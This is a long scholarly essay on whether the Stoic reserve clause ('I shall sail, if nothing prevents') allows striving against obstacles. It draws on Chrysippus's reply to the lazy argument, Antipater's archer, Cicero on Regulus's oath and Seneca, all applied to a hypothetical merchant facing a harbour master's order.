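# Whether the Stoic reserve clause permits striving to overcome obstacles to one's goals

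## The reserve clause and the question it leaves open

The reserve clause, or reservation, is a proviso that the ancient Stoics attached to their plans, as in "I shall sail, if nothing prevents". Its Greek name is *hupexhairesis*, and Seneca, writing in Latin, called it *exceptio*. Someone who plans this way pursues an aim while allowing from the start that something may stop him, and the Stoics expected him to bear failure more easily as a result. It is less clear what he should do when he meets an obstacle that he could still do something about. He may be free to fight it, or he may have already agreed to give way by adding the proviso.

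Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BCE, and Chrysippus, who led it from about 230 to 206 BCE, was its main theorist. Chrysippus reportedly wrote more than 150 works, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* explains that no complete work by any of the first three heads of the school survives. The complete Stoic books we have date from Roman times. The best known are by Seneca, who advised the emperor Nero; Epictetus, a former slave whose student Arrian wrote down his teaching; and the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who made philosophical notes for his own use. Historians depend on later compilers and the school's opponents for the older doctrine.

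### What a Stoic pursues, and how he comes to act

The Stoics held that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Everything else, including life, health and wealth, is "indifferent", meaning it makes no difference to whether a life is happy. *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition), Diogenes Laertius's ancient collection of philosophers' lives and doctrines, preserves two of their arguments. First, a good thing by its nature benefits, as a hot thing warms, but wealth and health benefit no more than they harm. Second, nothing that people can use badly is good, and people can use wealth and health badly. Posidonius, himself a Stoic, disagreed and counted health and wealth among the goods.

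A Stoic can care about things he calls "indifferent". Diogenes Laertius distinguishes two senses of the word. In the first, a thing stirs no inclination at all, such as whether the number of hairs on one's head is odd or even. In the second, things such as health and wealth do stir inclination, and they have value because they help a person to live a natural life. The Stoics called these preferred indifferents, and they called the proper attitude towards them selection, which means pursuing a thing without judging it good. Aristo of Chios, an early associate of the school, wanted to drop the distinction and treat all indifferents alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marcus Aurelius* reports Cicero's reply that wisdom would then have no function, since a wise person would have no grounds for choosing one thing over another.

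So the Stoic goes after health or profit with some energy, and he can select well even if he never gets what he selects. The Stoics compared this to dancing, in which the dancer succeeds without obtaining anything. Ancient critics found the position incoherent because they could not see why anyone should exert himself for health if happiness is the aim of everything one does and health contributes nothing to it. One modern answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers promising, is that people who cannot see the future follow the will of Zeus most responsibly by selecting what usually accords with nature. On that view, someone who pursues health is acting on a well-founded guess about what Zeus intends. This answer is awkward for anyone who meets an obstacle, because the obstacle might look like evidence that the guess was wrong.

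In Stoic psychology, action comes from impulse (*horme*). The mind receives an impression that something is the thing to do and assents to it, and that assent is the impulse that produces the action, whether good or bad. *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* points out that Epictetus applied this even to the thief, who steals because he has judged stealing appropriate. Unlike other people, the sage, the ideal and fully wise person by whom the Stoics defined correct action, assents only to what he can know to be true. The heads of the school did not claim to be sages themselves.

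Scholars disagree about how far the Stoics' vocabulary shifted over time. Brennan (2000), in *Reservation in Stoic Ethics*, holds that the early Stoics used "impulse" for every kind of motivation, including the emotions, and that Epictetus narrowed it to the selection of indifferents. *Desire and impulse in Epictetus and the Older Stoics* argues that Epictetus stayed much closer to the older usage. On either view, a Stoic who has an impulse to sail has accepted that sailing is the thing for him to do, and he sets about doing it unless something stops him.

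The Stoics held that causes fully determine every event, and they identified this causal order, which they called fate, with the rational will of Zeus. They denied that this makes effort pointless. Chrysippus argued that a patient's recovery may depend on someone calling the doctor, in which case the call and the recovery are fated together. So even though fate has settled whether he recovers, a Stoic cannot conclude that calling the doctor is useless, nor can he assume that the call will work.

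### The clause and its sources

Modern books on Stoicism often mention the reserve clause, but the ancient evidence for it is thin. Brennan counts six Greek passages that mention it explicitly: two from Epictetus, three from Marcus Aurelius and one from Stobaeus, a late-antique anthologist. In one, from the *Encheiridion*, or handbook, Epictetus tells the beginner to give up desire for the time being and to use only impulse and aversion, "lightly and with reservation". According to Stobaeus's extract, nothing happens to the sage contrary to his desire or impulse, because he does everything with reservation and nothing that opposes him is unforeseen.

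None of the six passages defines the term, and its etymology is little help. Even Simplicius, who wrote a commentary on the *Encheiridion* in the sixth century, misread "with reservation" as advice to withdraw little by little from disorderly habits. Brennan reasonably rejects this reading because Stobaeus ascribes reservation to the sage, who has no disorderly habits to correct.

The usual definition comes from Latin. Seneca uses the word *exceptio* in two passages of *On Benefits*, and his examples of its wording are all "if" clauses. The sailing example comes from a third passage, in *On Tranquillity of Mind*, which does not use the word. Scholars include it because its sentences have the same form. They dispute whether the "if" clause belongs to what the Stoic aims at or only to his forecast.

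The total depends slightly on what one counts. Robertson (2013), in *Action with a "Reserve Clause" in Marcus Aurelius*, finds five passages in Marcus where Brennan has three. One of the extra two is a quotation from Epictetus, which Brennan lists under Epictetus's name. In the other, *Meditations* 8.41, which Brennan does not list, Marcus describes the opposite case, an effort made without any reservation, and says that an obstacle to such an effort is an evil to the person making it. In a footnote, Brennan adds an ancient marginal comment on the *Iliad* that recommends making promises with reservation because fortune is uncertain. He suspects that the comment is Stoic, though the standard collections of Stoic fragments omit it.

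Even with these additions, the list is short, and most of the passages are late. The case for dating the clause to the school's first century rests on Stobaeus's summary and on a remark about illness by Chrysippus that doesn't contain the term. Any account of what the clause permits has to draw on the rest of Stoic ethics as well as these few sentences.

### A merchant and a harbour master

Suppose that a merchant in Piraeus has loaded his ship and intends to leave for Rhodes in the morning, if nothing prevents him. Robertson compares the reserve clause with a passage in a New Testament letter in which James rebukes people who announce that they will go to some city, spend a year there and make money, and says they ought to add "if it is the Lord's will". The merchant is an ordinary Stoic who regards the profit as a preferred indifferent and has judged that he should make the voyage. The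 harbour master can detain ships.

Four things might keep the merchant in port. The first is a storm, which he can neither argue with nor wrong. He can wait for it to pass, or reef his sails and go anyway. The second is a thief who steals his sails during the night. The merchant could post a guard beforehand or chase the thief afterwards, and few people would think he owed it to the thief not to sail.

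The harbour master might also order the ship to stay because the merchant has not paid his port dues, or because there is fever on board, and he might have the legal authority to do so. Or he might give the order in the same words with no authority, because a rival trader has bribed him. Both orders are interruptions, meaning obstacles in which another party stops the agent or orders him to stop. Most people would say that the merchant should treat the two orders differently from each other and from bad weather.

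Yet if the ship is still at its mooring at noon, "something prevented it" is equally true in all four cases. The proviso contains no distinction between weather and crime, or between an official doing his job and one abusing it. If the merchant owes the lawful order something he does not owe the thief, the reason has to come from elsewhere, presumably from Stoic views on justice and a citizen's duties.

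### Three kinds of failure

Timing matters as much as the type of obstacle. "Accept what prevents you" is quite different advice depending on whether the failure has already happened, is certain to happen or can still be avoided.

Sometimes the failure has already happened, as when Zeno lost his cargo in a shipwreck. Diogenes Laertius says that Zeno was carrying purple from Phoenicia to Piraeus when he was shipwrecked. He went up to Athens, sat down in a bookseller's shop and so came to philosophy. He reportedly said later that he had made a prosperous voyage when he was shipwrecked. In another version, he sold the cargo safely in Athens before turning to philosophy. In the shipwreck version, he had nothing left to resist and could choose only his attitude and what to do next.

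*A failure known to be coming.* The ship is due to sail in the morning, but this evening a falling crane broke its hull, and no shipwright can repair it in time. Chrysippus said that as long as the future was unclear to him, he would hold to whatever was better suited to obtaining the things that accord with nature, such as health, but that if he knew he was fated to be ill now, he would even have an impulse towards being ill. A merchant who followed him would stop trying to sail in the morning once he knew that he could not.

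A *preventable failure* is one that has not happened yet and that the merchant could still avert. Suppose the harbour master has received a complaint about the ship and will decide at dawn whether to detain it. Tonight the merchant could pay what he owes or argue his case. He could also bribe a clerk or sail away in the dark.

A failure is preventable, in the sense needed here, when the outcome still depends on what the merchant does and he does not know how it will turn out. A determinist can accept that some failures are preventable in this sense, even though there is another sense in which the merchant cannot avert the failure if fate has settled that the ship will stay. Chrysippus maintained that some things are possible even though they never happen, and his answer about the doctor shows how effort can be one of the causes through which fate works.

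That makes the boundary between certain and preventable failure partly a matter of knowledge, and it is easy to misjudge. A tired or timid merchant may hear about the complaint, conclude that Zeus does not want him to sail, and give up, although he does not know what Zeus wants. On Brennan's account, the sage will not assent to "I shall be healthy tomorrow", because it might turn out false. By the same standard, he should not assent to "I shall be ill tomorrow" merely because he has met somebody with a cough.

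### When something "prevents" a voyage

The merchant's proviso is easy to apply to the sunken ship and the broken hull, because something has prevented him, or certainly will, and he adjusts. It is much harder to apply while the complaint is still pending with the harbour master, because "prevents" has two readings.

On an early reading, something prevents the voyage as soon as it would stop the ship if the merchant did nothing about it. The complaint already counts as preventing the voyage, and "I shall sail, if nothing prevents" comes close to a promise to withdraw when trouble appears. On a late reading, something prevents the voyage only if it still stops the ship after the merchant has done whatever he may properly do. The sentence then only concedes that he might fail. Without limits, the early reading is too broad. An ordinary headwind would stop a ship whose crew did nothing, so a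 merchant who followed this reading would give up at every headwind and never trade. But someone could defend a restricted version, in which the merchant works through routine difficulties and yields to orders. The words "if nothing prevents" neither support that restriction nor rule it out.

The logical form of the clause does not settle which reading is right either. "If nothing prevents, I shall sail" does not imply that the merchant must sit still if something does prevent him, or that he may act to make sure nothing does. Everyday provisos of the same form differ on this point, depending on the speaker's reason for including the condition. A guest who promises to come to dinner if the road is clear may shovel the snow off it, but one who promises to come if the host's mother does not object should not intercept her letters to keep an objection from arriving.

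Bringing in Zeus does not help either. Brad Inwood, whose work on Stoic psychology made the reserve clause central to modern discussion, paraphrased it as "unless it goes against Zeus' plan". Brennan accepts the paraphrase, since for a Stoic whatever intervenes is part of that plan, but he observes that the resulting sentence cannot be false. Zeus willed the outcome whether the ship stays in port or the merchant persuades the harbour master and sails at noon. Because the sentence is true whatever the merchant does, he cannot use it to decide whether to go and see the harbour master tonight.

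This merchant's case raises two questions. The first is whether the reserve clause permits him to resist, that is, to work against an obstacle he might overcome while still acting with reservation. The second is what he would have to add to the clause in order to accept detention in advance. Advance acceptance requires more than obedience. A merchant who would obey a detention order, but who leaves before dawn so that nobody can hand him one, has not disobeyed, but he has not accepted being stopped either. To accept it in advance is to commit both to complying with the interruption and to not working to prevent it. He might make that commitment by giving his word to the harbour master, by holding a post that carries the duty, or by adopting a rule of deferring to port officials. He might also just not mind whether anyone stops him.

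## Chrysippus and Antipater on effort while the outcome is unknown

In a remark that Epictetus quotes in *Discourses* 2.6.9, Chrysippus says he would hold to what suits health while the future was unclear, but would have an impulse towards illness if he knew it was fated for him now. The remark fits the merchant's situation on the night before the harbour master decides. In Brennan's translation, Chrysippus says he pursues things like health because God himself made him "selective of these things". He adds that a foot, if it had a mind, would have an impulse to get muddy.

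So a Stoic who does not know the outcome keeps pursuing health or a voyage, but Chrysippus does not say here how hard the Stoic may press against someone who stands in his way. Chrysippus says more about this in his reply to the "lazy argument", an ancient objection that effort is useless if everything is fated, and in a comparison with a runner. Antipater of Tarsus, who led the school in the middle of the second century BCE, went further and made effort part of his definition of the best life.

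### Knowing that a failure is coming

Epictetus says in the preceding discourse (2.5.24) that a foot taken by itself is better off clean, but as part of a person it must step into mud, tread on thorns, and sometimes be cut off for the sake of the whole body. The Stoics thought of each human being as a part of the cosmos in much the same way. Epictetus goes on to compare people with ears of corn, which grow so that they can dry and dry so that they can be reaped (George Long's translation, on Perseus).

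A Stoic accepts a failure that he knows to be coming as well as one that has already happened. The word "now" in Chrysippus's remark may suggest an illness that has already begun, and Brennan, who uses the passage in his case against conditional impulses, gives waking up ill as an example of how one might find out. But Chrysippus contrasts what he knows with what is still unclear to him, which is what comes next. The foot in his comparison is presumably clean when it has the impulse, with the mud still ahead of it. Chrysippus's own impulse would change as soon as he knew that he was going to be ill, even if he felt perfectly well.

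Chrysippus believed in divination, so he had reason to take foreknowledge seriously. In Cicero's *De Fato* (1942 translation), he maintains that Cypselus's reign at Corinth was not necessary, although Apollo's oracle had announced it a thousand years earlier. Someone who trusted such an oracle could know about a failure long before it happened, while others were still working to avert it.

Such knowledge may settle very little, however. A man who learns that he is fated to be ill now has not learned how long the illness will last or whether he will survive it. Since those points are still unclear to him, by Chrysippus's own rule he should go on doing what is suited to recovery. Similarly, the merchant with the broken hull does not know whether he will sail next week, so he can send for a shipwright. Chrysippus does not explain what an impulse towards illness would lead a person to do. Presumably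 he would not try to make himself ill, but he might stop struggling against the illness and do whatever a sick person ought to do.

Suppose the merchant hears about the complaint, decides to go home to bed, and then says truthfully that he knows he will not sail. He knows this only because he has decided not to try, so he can hardly offer it as his reason for not trying. To justify giving up, he would need to know that the voyage will fail even if he does everything he properly can, and he is unlikely to know that on the evening before the decision. The lazy argument was meant to show that he could be justified in giving up without knowing it.

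### The lazy argument

The Greek name is *argos logos*, and Cicero says that it deserves the name because anyone who followed it would do nothing at all in life. His example is a sick man wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
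3. Either it is fated that you will recover or it is fated that you will not.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument applies even if the man does not know which outcome is fated. It therefore threatens Chrysippus's rule that people should keep going because they do not know the outcome. If the argument is sound, not knowing the outcome is no reason to make an effort, since effort is wasted either way.

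Ferreira (2012), in *Is Diogenianus … a Source for Chrysippus' Reply to the Idle Argument?*, works out what "no point" must mean here. Calling the doctor makes a difference when two statements are both true: you will recover if you call him, and you will not recover if you don't. If recovery is fated, then by premise 1 you will recover even without the doctor, so the second statement is false. If recovery is not fated, then by premise 2 you will stay ill even if the doctor comes, so the first is false. Since one of the statements is false in either case, there is no point in calling him.

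Cicero notes that the argument works without the word "fate", as long as "you will recover from this illness" has been true, or false, from all eternity. So someone who rejects Stoic physics but thinks that there are already truths about the future also has to answer it, as Leibniz was still doing in 1710.

### Chrysippus's reply

Chrysippus believed that everything is fated, so he could not deny premise 3. Instead he attacked the words "whether or not" in the other two premises. He said that some matters are simple, such as "Socrates will die on that day", which holds whatever Socrates does. Others are complex. If it is fated that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, we cannot add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, we cannot infer that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events co-fated, and counted the patient's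 recovery and the call to the doctor among them.

The reply distinguishes the claim that a patient will recover from the claim that he would have recovered without the doctor. If the recovery is fated, only the first claim follows, because the doctor's visit may cause the recovery. Premise 1 seems obvious only to someone who confuses the two claims.

Hildebrandt (2022) points out in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* that the examples differ, since nobody can wrestle without an opponent but many patients get better without a doctor. She concludes that Chrysippus must have meant co-fated events to include every cause needed in the particular case, not only those that such an outcome always requires. The merchant's case depends on this reading, because many ships leave Piraeus without their owners calling on the harbour master the night before, but this one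 might not leave unless its owner does.

Socrates's death is a difficult example because, if everything happens through causes, his death on a given day ought to depend on the events that lead up to it. David Sedley connects the example with a dream in Plato's *Crito*, which Socrates, in prison, takes to mean that he will die on the third day. Sedley suggests that Socrates could have died that day in several ways, for instance by escaping and falling ill in flight. Susanne Bobzien, who wrote the standard modern study of Stoic determinism, objects that this still gives people an excuse for doing nothing, since any patient could say that his death from this disease might be fated in the simple way. She suspects that the original example was just "Socrates will die", or that Cicero made his version up. Ferreira proposes that "simple" and "complex" apply to descriptions of events, so that a vague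 description leaves out the causes and a fuller one includes them.

Bobzien's suspicion gets some support from Diogenianus, an ancient critic of Chrysippus, whose own example of a simple event is that every human being will die. Even if Sedley is right that some particular outcomes are fixed whatever anyone does, a person who does not know that his own outcome is among them would still have no reason to give up. Chrysippus's rule was made for people who do not know the future.

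Diogenianus, an Epicurean, also preserves some better examples in his attack on the second book of Chrysippus's *On Fate*. The Christian bishop Eusebius copied out the attack. In Ferreira's translation, Chrysippus says that a garment's survival is fated only together with someone's taking care of it. A man's escape from the enemy is fated together with his running away. If someone predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave the ring untouched, he adds, it would be absurd to expect Hegesarchus to fight with his hands down, because the prediction was based on how well he guards himself. Chrysippus concludes that many things cannot happen unless we want them and put our most intense effort into them.

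The obstacle facing both the boxer Hegesarchus and the fleeing man is another person who means them harm. The man runs from the enemy and Hegesarchus keeps up his guard, and Chrysippus treats this resistance as part of what is fated. If he had thought opposition was itself a sign to yield, these would be strange examples to choose. They are stronger evidence on this point than Cicero's example of the doctor, because nobody in that example is trying to keep the patient ill.

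Ferreira argues that the examples in Diogenianus come from a reply to a different objection, that nobody deserves praise or blame if everything is fated. He observes that people can praise a boxer for keeping up his guard but would not praise a wrestler for having an opponent. Bobzien takes the two reports to describe a single reply. Either way, Chrysippus held that outcomes can depend on us even though everything, including our own effort, is fated. Diogenianus thought this was a contradiction. He argued that if the garment survives because I chose to look after it, its survival is up to me and fate has nothing to do with it.

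Carneades, who led the sceptical Academy in the second century BCE, found the lazy argument unconvincing and used another against the Stoics. He argued that if everything has prior causes, everything is necessary and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything is fated. Appealing to co-fated events does not answer this argument, because Carneades was not claiming that effort has no effects. Chrysippus's defence compares a person to a cylinder on a slope. Someone has to push the cylinder, but it rolls because of its own shape. Likewise, an impression comes to us from outside, but our own character explains whether we assent to it. Whether that is enough for responsibility is still disputed. The merchant only wants to know whether going to see the harbour master could do any good, and on that question the reply to the lazy argument seems right.

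### Whether the reply gives anyone a motive

Alexander of Aphrodisias, an Aristotelian who wrote around 200 CE, revived the lazy argument in three forms, two of them close to the original. He argued that deliberation would gain us nothing, since we would have to do the same thing without it, and that people who believed in fate would give up everything that took hard work and choose easy pleasures. Hildebrandt thinks Chrysippus can answer both, because deliberation and hard work are among the causes of what happens.

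The remaining version is about the risk of holding a false belief. Alexander argues that if we cannot tell whether determinism is true, it is safer not to believe it. If it is true and people reject it, their mistake is only in words, because they will still do what they were fated to do. If it is false and people accept it, they may leave undone many things that they ought to have done. Hildebrandt considers this the most successful argument in his book because it requires only that the matter be uncertain and that ordinary people might have a good reason to slacken if they believed in fate, not that the Stoics be wrong.

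She doubts that Alexander's reason, that the outcome will be the same whatever one does, would mislead many people who had heard Chrysippus's reply. She suggests a better reason, which is that our characters come from causes outside us, so a reasonable person might doubt that his efforts are his own in any sense that would move him to make them. The Stoics could respond that Alexander's comparison leaves out the benefits of their doctrine, such as helping people to want what actually happens. Even so, he has identified a real danger, because Stoicism makes it tempting to reason like the timid merchant who misunderstands the doctrine and concludes from hearing about a complaint that Zeus is against the voyage.

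Recent scholars disagree about how much Chrysippus's reply to the lazy argument achieves. Soto (2024), in *El argumento perezoso y la respuesta de Crisipo*, argues that it leaves the main problem untouched, which is how someone who believes that the future is settled could still be motivated to act. In Soto's view, Chrysippus merely adds the motivation to the list of fated things, which is circular. Soto reports that Marcelo Boeri and Ricardo Salles are less critical. They think that the reply may not convince anyone who already believes that our actions must be free of fate to be ours, but that it does undermine the claim that effort is pointless. Bobzien considers it enough that the action is in the agent's control and is plausibly a necessary condition of the result.

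Soto is right that nobody gets out of bed because doing so is co-fated with something. But the lazy argument was supposed to prove that effort is useless, and Chrysippus could refute it without showing why health or a voyage is worth any effort. His remark about the foot contains at least the beginning of an answer to that separate question, which is that God made us creatures that select such things. His successors had to explain how that could be a reason for effort when the things selected are indifferent.

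### Antipater and the archer

According to Stobaeus, Antipater often defined the end of life, for the sake of which we should do everything else, as doing everything in one's power, constantly and without deviation, to obtain the preferred things that accord with nature. The effort aims at things like health, but obtaining them is not part of the end. On this definition, someone who does all he can to stay healthy and falls ill anyway lacks nothing that happiness requires.

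In Cicero's *On Ends* 3.22, the Stoic spokesman Cato explains the idea with an archer, who must do everything he can to shoot straight. That effort corresponds to the highest good, and hitting the target corresponds to a preferred indifferent, which is to be selected but not desired for its own sake. If a gust of wind carries the arrow off after the shot, the archer has still done what he set out to do as an archer.

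An archer who does not try to hit the target is not doing everything in his power, so the comparison does not recommend caring less about the target. If he notices a crosswind, he has to allow for it. If he puts down his bow because of the wind, he falls short of Antipater's standard, even though nobody could blame him for a miss. Likewise, if the merchant hears of the complaint and does nothing, he cannot say in the morning that he did everything in his power and that something prevented him. None of the passages that mention the reserve clause refers to Antipater, but a Stoic who accepted his definition would have good reason to adopt the late reading of "if nothing prevents", under which something counts as preventing the voyage only if it still stops the ship after a proper effort.

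According to Klein's *Making Sense of Stoic Indifferents*, Carneades' objection to this idea came from his principle that every skill aims at something other than its own exercise, as medicine aims at health. The Stoics regarded virtue as a skill that deals with natural things. If those things are worth aiming at, Carneades argued, the Stoics should either include them in happiness alongside virtue or admit that life has two ends. Plutarch, a Platonist writing some two centuries later, used the archer example against the Stoics in *On Common Conceptions*. He says it would be absurd to claim that an archer does everything in his power for the sake of doing everything in his power, rather than to hit the target. He also asks what is rational about selecting things that are neither useful nor valuable.

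Plutarch reports the Stoic answer while attacking it. The goal is to select natural things sensibly, and the things themselves are the material for doing so, just as a painter needs paint and has to choose the right colours but does not paint in order to have paint. Natural things therefore have "selective value", a term Antipater reputedly introduced, apparently because of Carneades.

That comparison explains why virtue needs material to work on, but not why the Stoic should pick health over illness, since either could serve. Klein shows that the Stoics could not solve this problem by calling health a very small good. A small good added to virtue would make a happy person slightly happier, and the Stoics denied that happiness has degrees. Yet some of their own comparisons suggest that health is a small good. Cicero has them say that bodily advantages beside virtue are like a lamp in sunlight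 or a drop of honey in the Aegean.

Klein's solution resembles the modern answer that someone who pursues health is making a well-founded guess about what Zeus intends. He treats the value of preferred indifferents as evidence about which action is appropriate. If an action would protect someone's health, that is a reason to believe it is the appropriate one, not a separate goal that competes with virtue. Klein presents this as a reconstruction, because little direct evidence survives of how the later Stoics answered Carneades, but it fits Chrysippus's remark about the foot well. While the future is unclear, the usual connection between nature and health is the best evidence a person has, and he acts on it. When he learns that he is fated to be ill, he has better evidence, and his earlier reason to pursue health lapses without conflict.

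On Klein's account, the merchant should ask how much he can infer from the complaint against his ship, and it seems he can infer very little. Hegesarchus could not have inferred from his opponent's punches that he was fated to take a beating, because his own guard would help decide whether he did. The complaint is a reason for the merchant to find out what the harbour master wants. It would become evidence that he should stay in port only if he learned something further, for instance that there really was fever on board.

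Plutarch's archer remains a difficulty for anyone who thinks that the whole point of making an effort can be the effort itself. But people do something close to this when they play games. A man playing draughts with a friend tries to win, and the game would be spoiled if he did not, but he may have everything he came for even if he loses. It is much less certain that someone could live his entire life this way, and the Stoics did not claim to know anyone who had.

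### The runner

Taken literally, "everything in one's power" would include bribing the clerk, but Chrysippus had already set a limit on such effort. In *On Duties* 3.42, Cicero quotes him as saying that a runner in the stadium should strive as hard as he can to win, but must not trip his competitor or push him away with his hand. Likewise, in life it is fair to seek what is useful to oneself, but not right to take it from somebody else.

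Everyone else in the race is trying to beat Chrysippus's runner, and several of them may be able to. When another man draws level, the runner should run harder. Chrysippus does not suggest that he should slow down, or take a faster rival as a sign that Zeus wants him to lose. Opposition is therefore no reason for him to give up while the race is undecided. But Chrysippus does forbid him to trip a rival, even if he could do it unseen and be sure of winning.

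Antipater seems to have set a strict limit on what one may do to reach a goal. Cicero describes a dispute between him and his teacher, Diogenes of Babylon, about a merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine (*On Duties* 3.50–53). The merchant knows that more ships are on their way and could get a much higher price by keeping quiet. Diogenes thought this was permissible as long as the merchant broke no law and told no lies. Antipater thought the merchant must tell the buyers everything he knew. Although Antipater defined the end as doing everything in one's power, he expected the merchant to give up an advantage that was within his power and, according to Diogenes, fair.

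The merchant in Piraeus can therefore pay what he owes, bring witnesses and argue his case until the harbour master decides. He cannot bribe the clerk or, if a rival made the complaint, have the rival beaten up. It is less clear whether he may slip out of the harbour before dawn. He would not be tripping or pushing anyone, and the harbour master is more like an official who may call the runners back to the line than a competitor for the prize. Chrysippus's comparison does not cover a runner who sees that the official is about to call him back and sprints away to avoid hearing the call.

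## Cicero and Seneca on plans, promises and oaths that allow exceptions

Chrysippus's remark about the runner survives because Cicero quoted it in *On Duties*, a treatise he wrote for his son in 44 BC. The same book tells the story of Marcus Atilius Regulus, a Roman general whom the Carthaginians captured during the First Punic War. They let him travel to Rome to arrange an exchange of prisoners after he swore to return if it did not take place. No exchange took place, and he returned to Carthage expecting torture, although he could have stayed in Rome and his friends and relatives tried to keep him there.

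About a century later, Seneca held that a wise man attaches the proviso "if nothing happens to prevent" to everything he undertakes, including his promises. If Seneca was right, it is unclear why Regulus could not have appealed to it and stayed in Rome.

Cicero belonged to the sceptical Academy, though he took much of *On Duties* from the Stoic Panaetius. Panaetius had promised to discuss cases where the right course seems to conflict with the advantageous one, but he never did. Cicero therefore wrote the third book largely on his own, drawing on debates among other Stoics. His defence of Regulus shows what someone could argue from Stoic premises, but the school itself may have taught something different.

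### Promises that Cicero would break

The Roman praetors, who ran the courts, declared in their edicts that they would uphold agreements not obtained by force or criminal fraud. Cicero thinks people need not always keep even these. The sun god promised his son Phaethon anything he wished, and Phaethon asked to drive his father's chariot and died doing so. It would have been much better for Phaethon if his father had broken the promise. Agamemnon vowed to give Diana the most beautiful creature born that year in his kingdom, which turned out to be his daughter Iphigenia. Cicero says he should have broken the vow rather than commit such a horrible crime. He also says people should not return a sword left with them if its owner has since gone mad, or money if the man who left it now means to make war on their country.

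Nothing prevents the promiser from keeping his word in any of these cases. Agamemnon can sacrifice his daughter, but it would be a terrible thing to do. Cicero's exceptions depend on what a person ought to do, whereas the merchant's "if nothing prevents" seems at first to depend on what he is able to do.

Self-interest plays a larger part in another case. A man gives a patient a remedy for dropsy on condition that he never uses it again once it has cured him. Years later the disease comes back, and the giver refuses to let him use the remedy again. Cicero thinks the patient may use it anyway, because the refusal is heartless and the treatment would do the giver no harm. So a person may sometimes break an agreement to save his own life, which Regulus refused to do.

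Cicero is much less forgiving of people who fake an excuse. According to the tragedians, Ulysses pretended to be mad to avoid joining the expedition to Troy, although he had been the first to propose the oath that bound the Greeks to go. Another Greek, Palamedes, exposed him. Cicero notes that Homer never hints at this story, but he still condemns the trick. Ulysses tried to avoid being asked to serve rather than openly refusing, much as the merchant would by sailing before the harbour master could hand him an order.

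### Regulus and the terms of his oath

In Cicero's version, Regulus swore to go back to Carthage unless the Romans returned certain noble prisoners. He explained his errand to the senate but declined to vote, saying that he was not a senator while an oath bound him to the enemy. He then argued against the exchange because the prisoners were young men and good officers, while he was old. The senate agreed, and he went back. Polybius describes his capture but does not mention the embassy, and many modern historians doubt that it happened, but the argument does not depend on whether it did.

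Cicero considers the objections that Regulus had nothing to fear from Jupiter, since philosophers agree that the gods never get angry, and that even an angry Jupiter could not have hurt him more than he hurt himself. Cicero replies that a man who swears an oath calls a god to witness his promise, and that justice and good faith, not fear, then oblige him to keep it. The objection about hurt also assumes that pain is an evil, which the Stoics denied. The same view is his reply to critics who quote the proverb about choosing the lesser of two evils, since for a Stoic perjury is an evil and torture is not. Cicero adds that even less strict philosophers consider wrongdoing the worst evil.

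Other critics appealed to the character of the Carthaginians. In a tragedy by Accius, King Atreus says that he has never given his word to the faithless and never will. Cicero thinks the line suits a wicked king, but suspects that anyone who adopts it as a principle is looking for a loophole. Rome was fighting a declared war against a lawful enemy, and the laws of war bound both sides. But someone who swears to pay pirates a ransom and then keeps the money has not committed perjury, because pirates are not lawful enemies and no oath can bind them and their victims to each other.

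The objection that an oath extorted by force does not bind is harder to answer, especially since Cicero has recently quoted edicts that exclude agreements made under force. He exclaims that nobody can use force on a brave man, but this is a poor argument, because a brave man can still be held prisoner. He also tells how the young Titus Manlius held a sword over the tribune Marcus Pomponius until Pomponius swore to drop a prosecution of Manlius's father. Pomponius kept the oath and explained to the people why he had to. The story shows that the Romans took such oaths very seriously, but not that they were right to. Cicero comes closer to a good answer when he mentions the laws of war. Every prisoner on parole has sworn under some pressure, and if that pressure cancelled the oath, no army would let a prisoner go home on his word.

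Regulus's oath required him to return only if the Romans kept their prisoners, so he could have argued for the exchange, won, and stayed in Rome without breaking his word. The Carthaginians presumably hoped he would. Cicero believes that the senate would have approved the exchange if Regulus had not spoken so strongly against it. His return to captivity was therefore an interruption he could have prevented without deceit.

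So the oath explains only half of his advance acceptance. Regulus had sworn to comply, but the oath left him free to urge the senate to approve the exchange, and he didn't because he thought it would harm Rome. Cicero also distinguishes the two acts. He gives Regulus little credit for going back, since nobody in those days could have done otherwise, and praises him most for speaking against the exchange.

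A merchant who has promised only to obey a detention order is in much the same position. He can spend the evening arguing against the order without breaking his promise. Another of Cicero's stories bears on whether he can also sail before anyone delivers it. After the battle of Cannae, Hannibal sent ten Roman prisoners to negotiate an exchange and made them swear to come back if they failed. One of them left the camp, returned a little later pretending he had forgotten something, and set out again. He then stayed in Rome, claiming he had already kept his oath by returning to the camp. Cicero says the deceit only made the perjury worse, and the senate sent the man back to Hannibal in chains.

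Cicero holds that an oath binds a man to do what he clearly understood it to require when he swore it. If the merchant has promised to abide by the harbour master's decision, both men will have understood that he would wait for it. He would then break his word by sailing at four in the morning, just as the prisoner broke his. If the merchant has promised nothing, the story of the prisoner does not apply to him.

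Cicero sometimes expects a man to give up even an honest plea. Gaius Mancinus, who had made an unauthorised treaty with the Numantines, a people in Spain, supported a bill to hand him over to them. Quintus Pompeius, in the same position, begged for the bill against him to be rejected, and it was. Cicero considers Mancinus the more honourable of the two, although Pompeius only pleaded. Presumably he thought that Rome could decently repudiate such a treaty only by giving up the man who had made it. By the same reasoning, the merchant who knows there is fever on board should not talk the harbour master out of detaining the ship, even if he could.

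### What the sage expects

Seneca gives the sailing formula in *On Peace of Mind* (often called *On Tranquillity of Mind*), an essay addressed to his friend Serenus. He advises against taking on unnecessary business, because a man who does many things often puts himself in Fortune's power. A man should take on as much as duty requires, but he should never rely on Fortune in what he promises himself. So he says "I will set sail unless anything happens to prevent me", and likewise that he will be praetor, or that his investments will do well, unless something goes wrong.

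Seneca concludes that nothing happens to the sage that he did not expect, but he immediately limits this claim. The sage is exempt from human mistakes but not from human accidents. Things turn out as he thought they would, though not always as he wished, because his first thought was that something might obstruct his plans. If his ship sinks, he loses something he was trying to keep and is spared only the surprise. Seneca adds that a disappointed wish must hurt less when a man was never confident of success.

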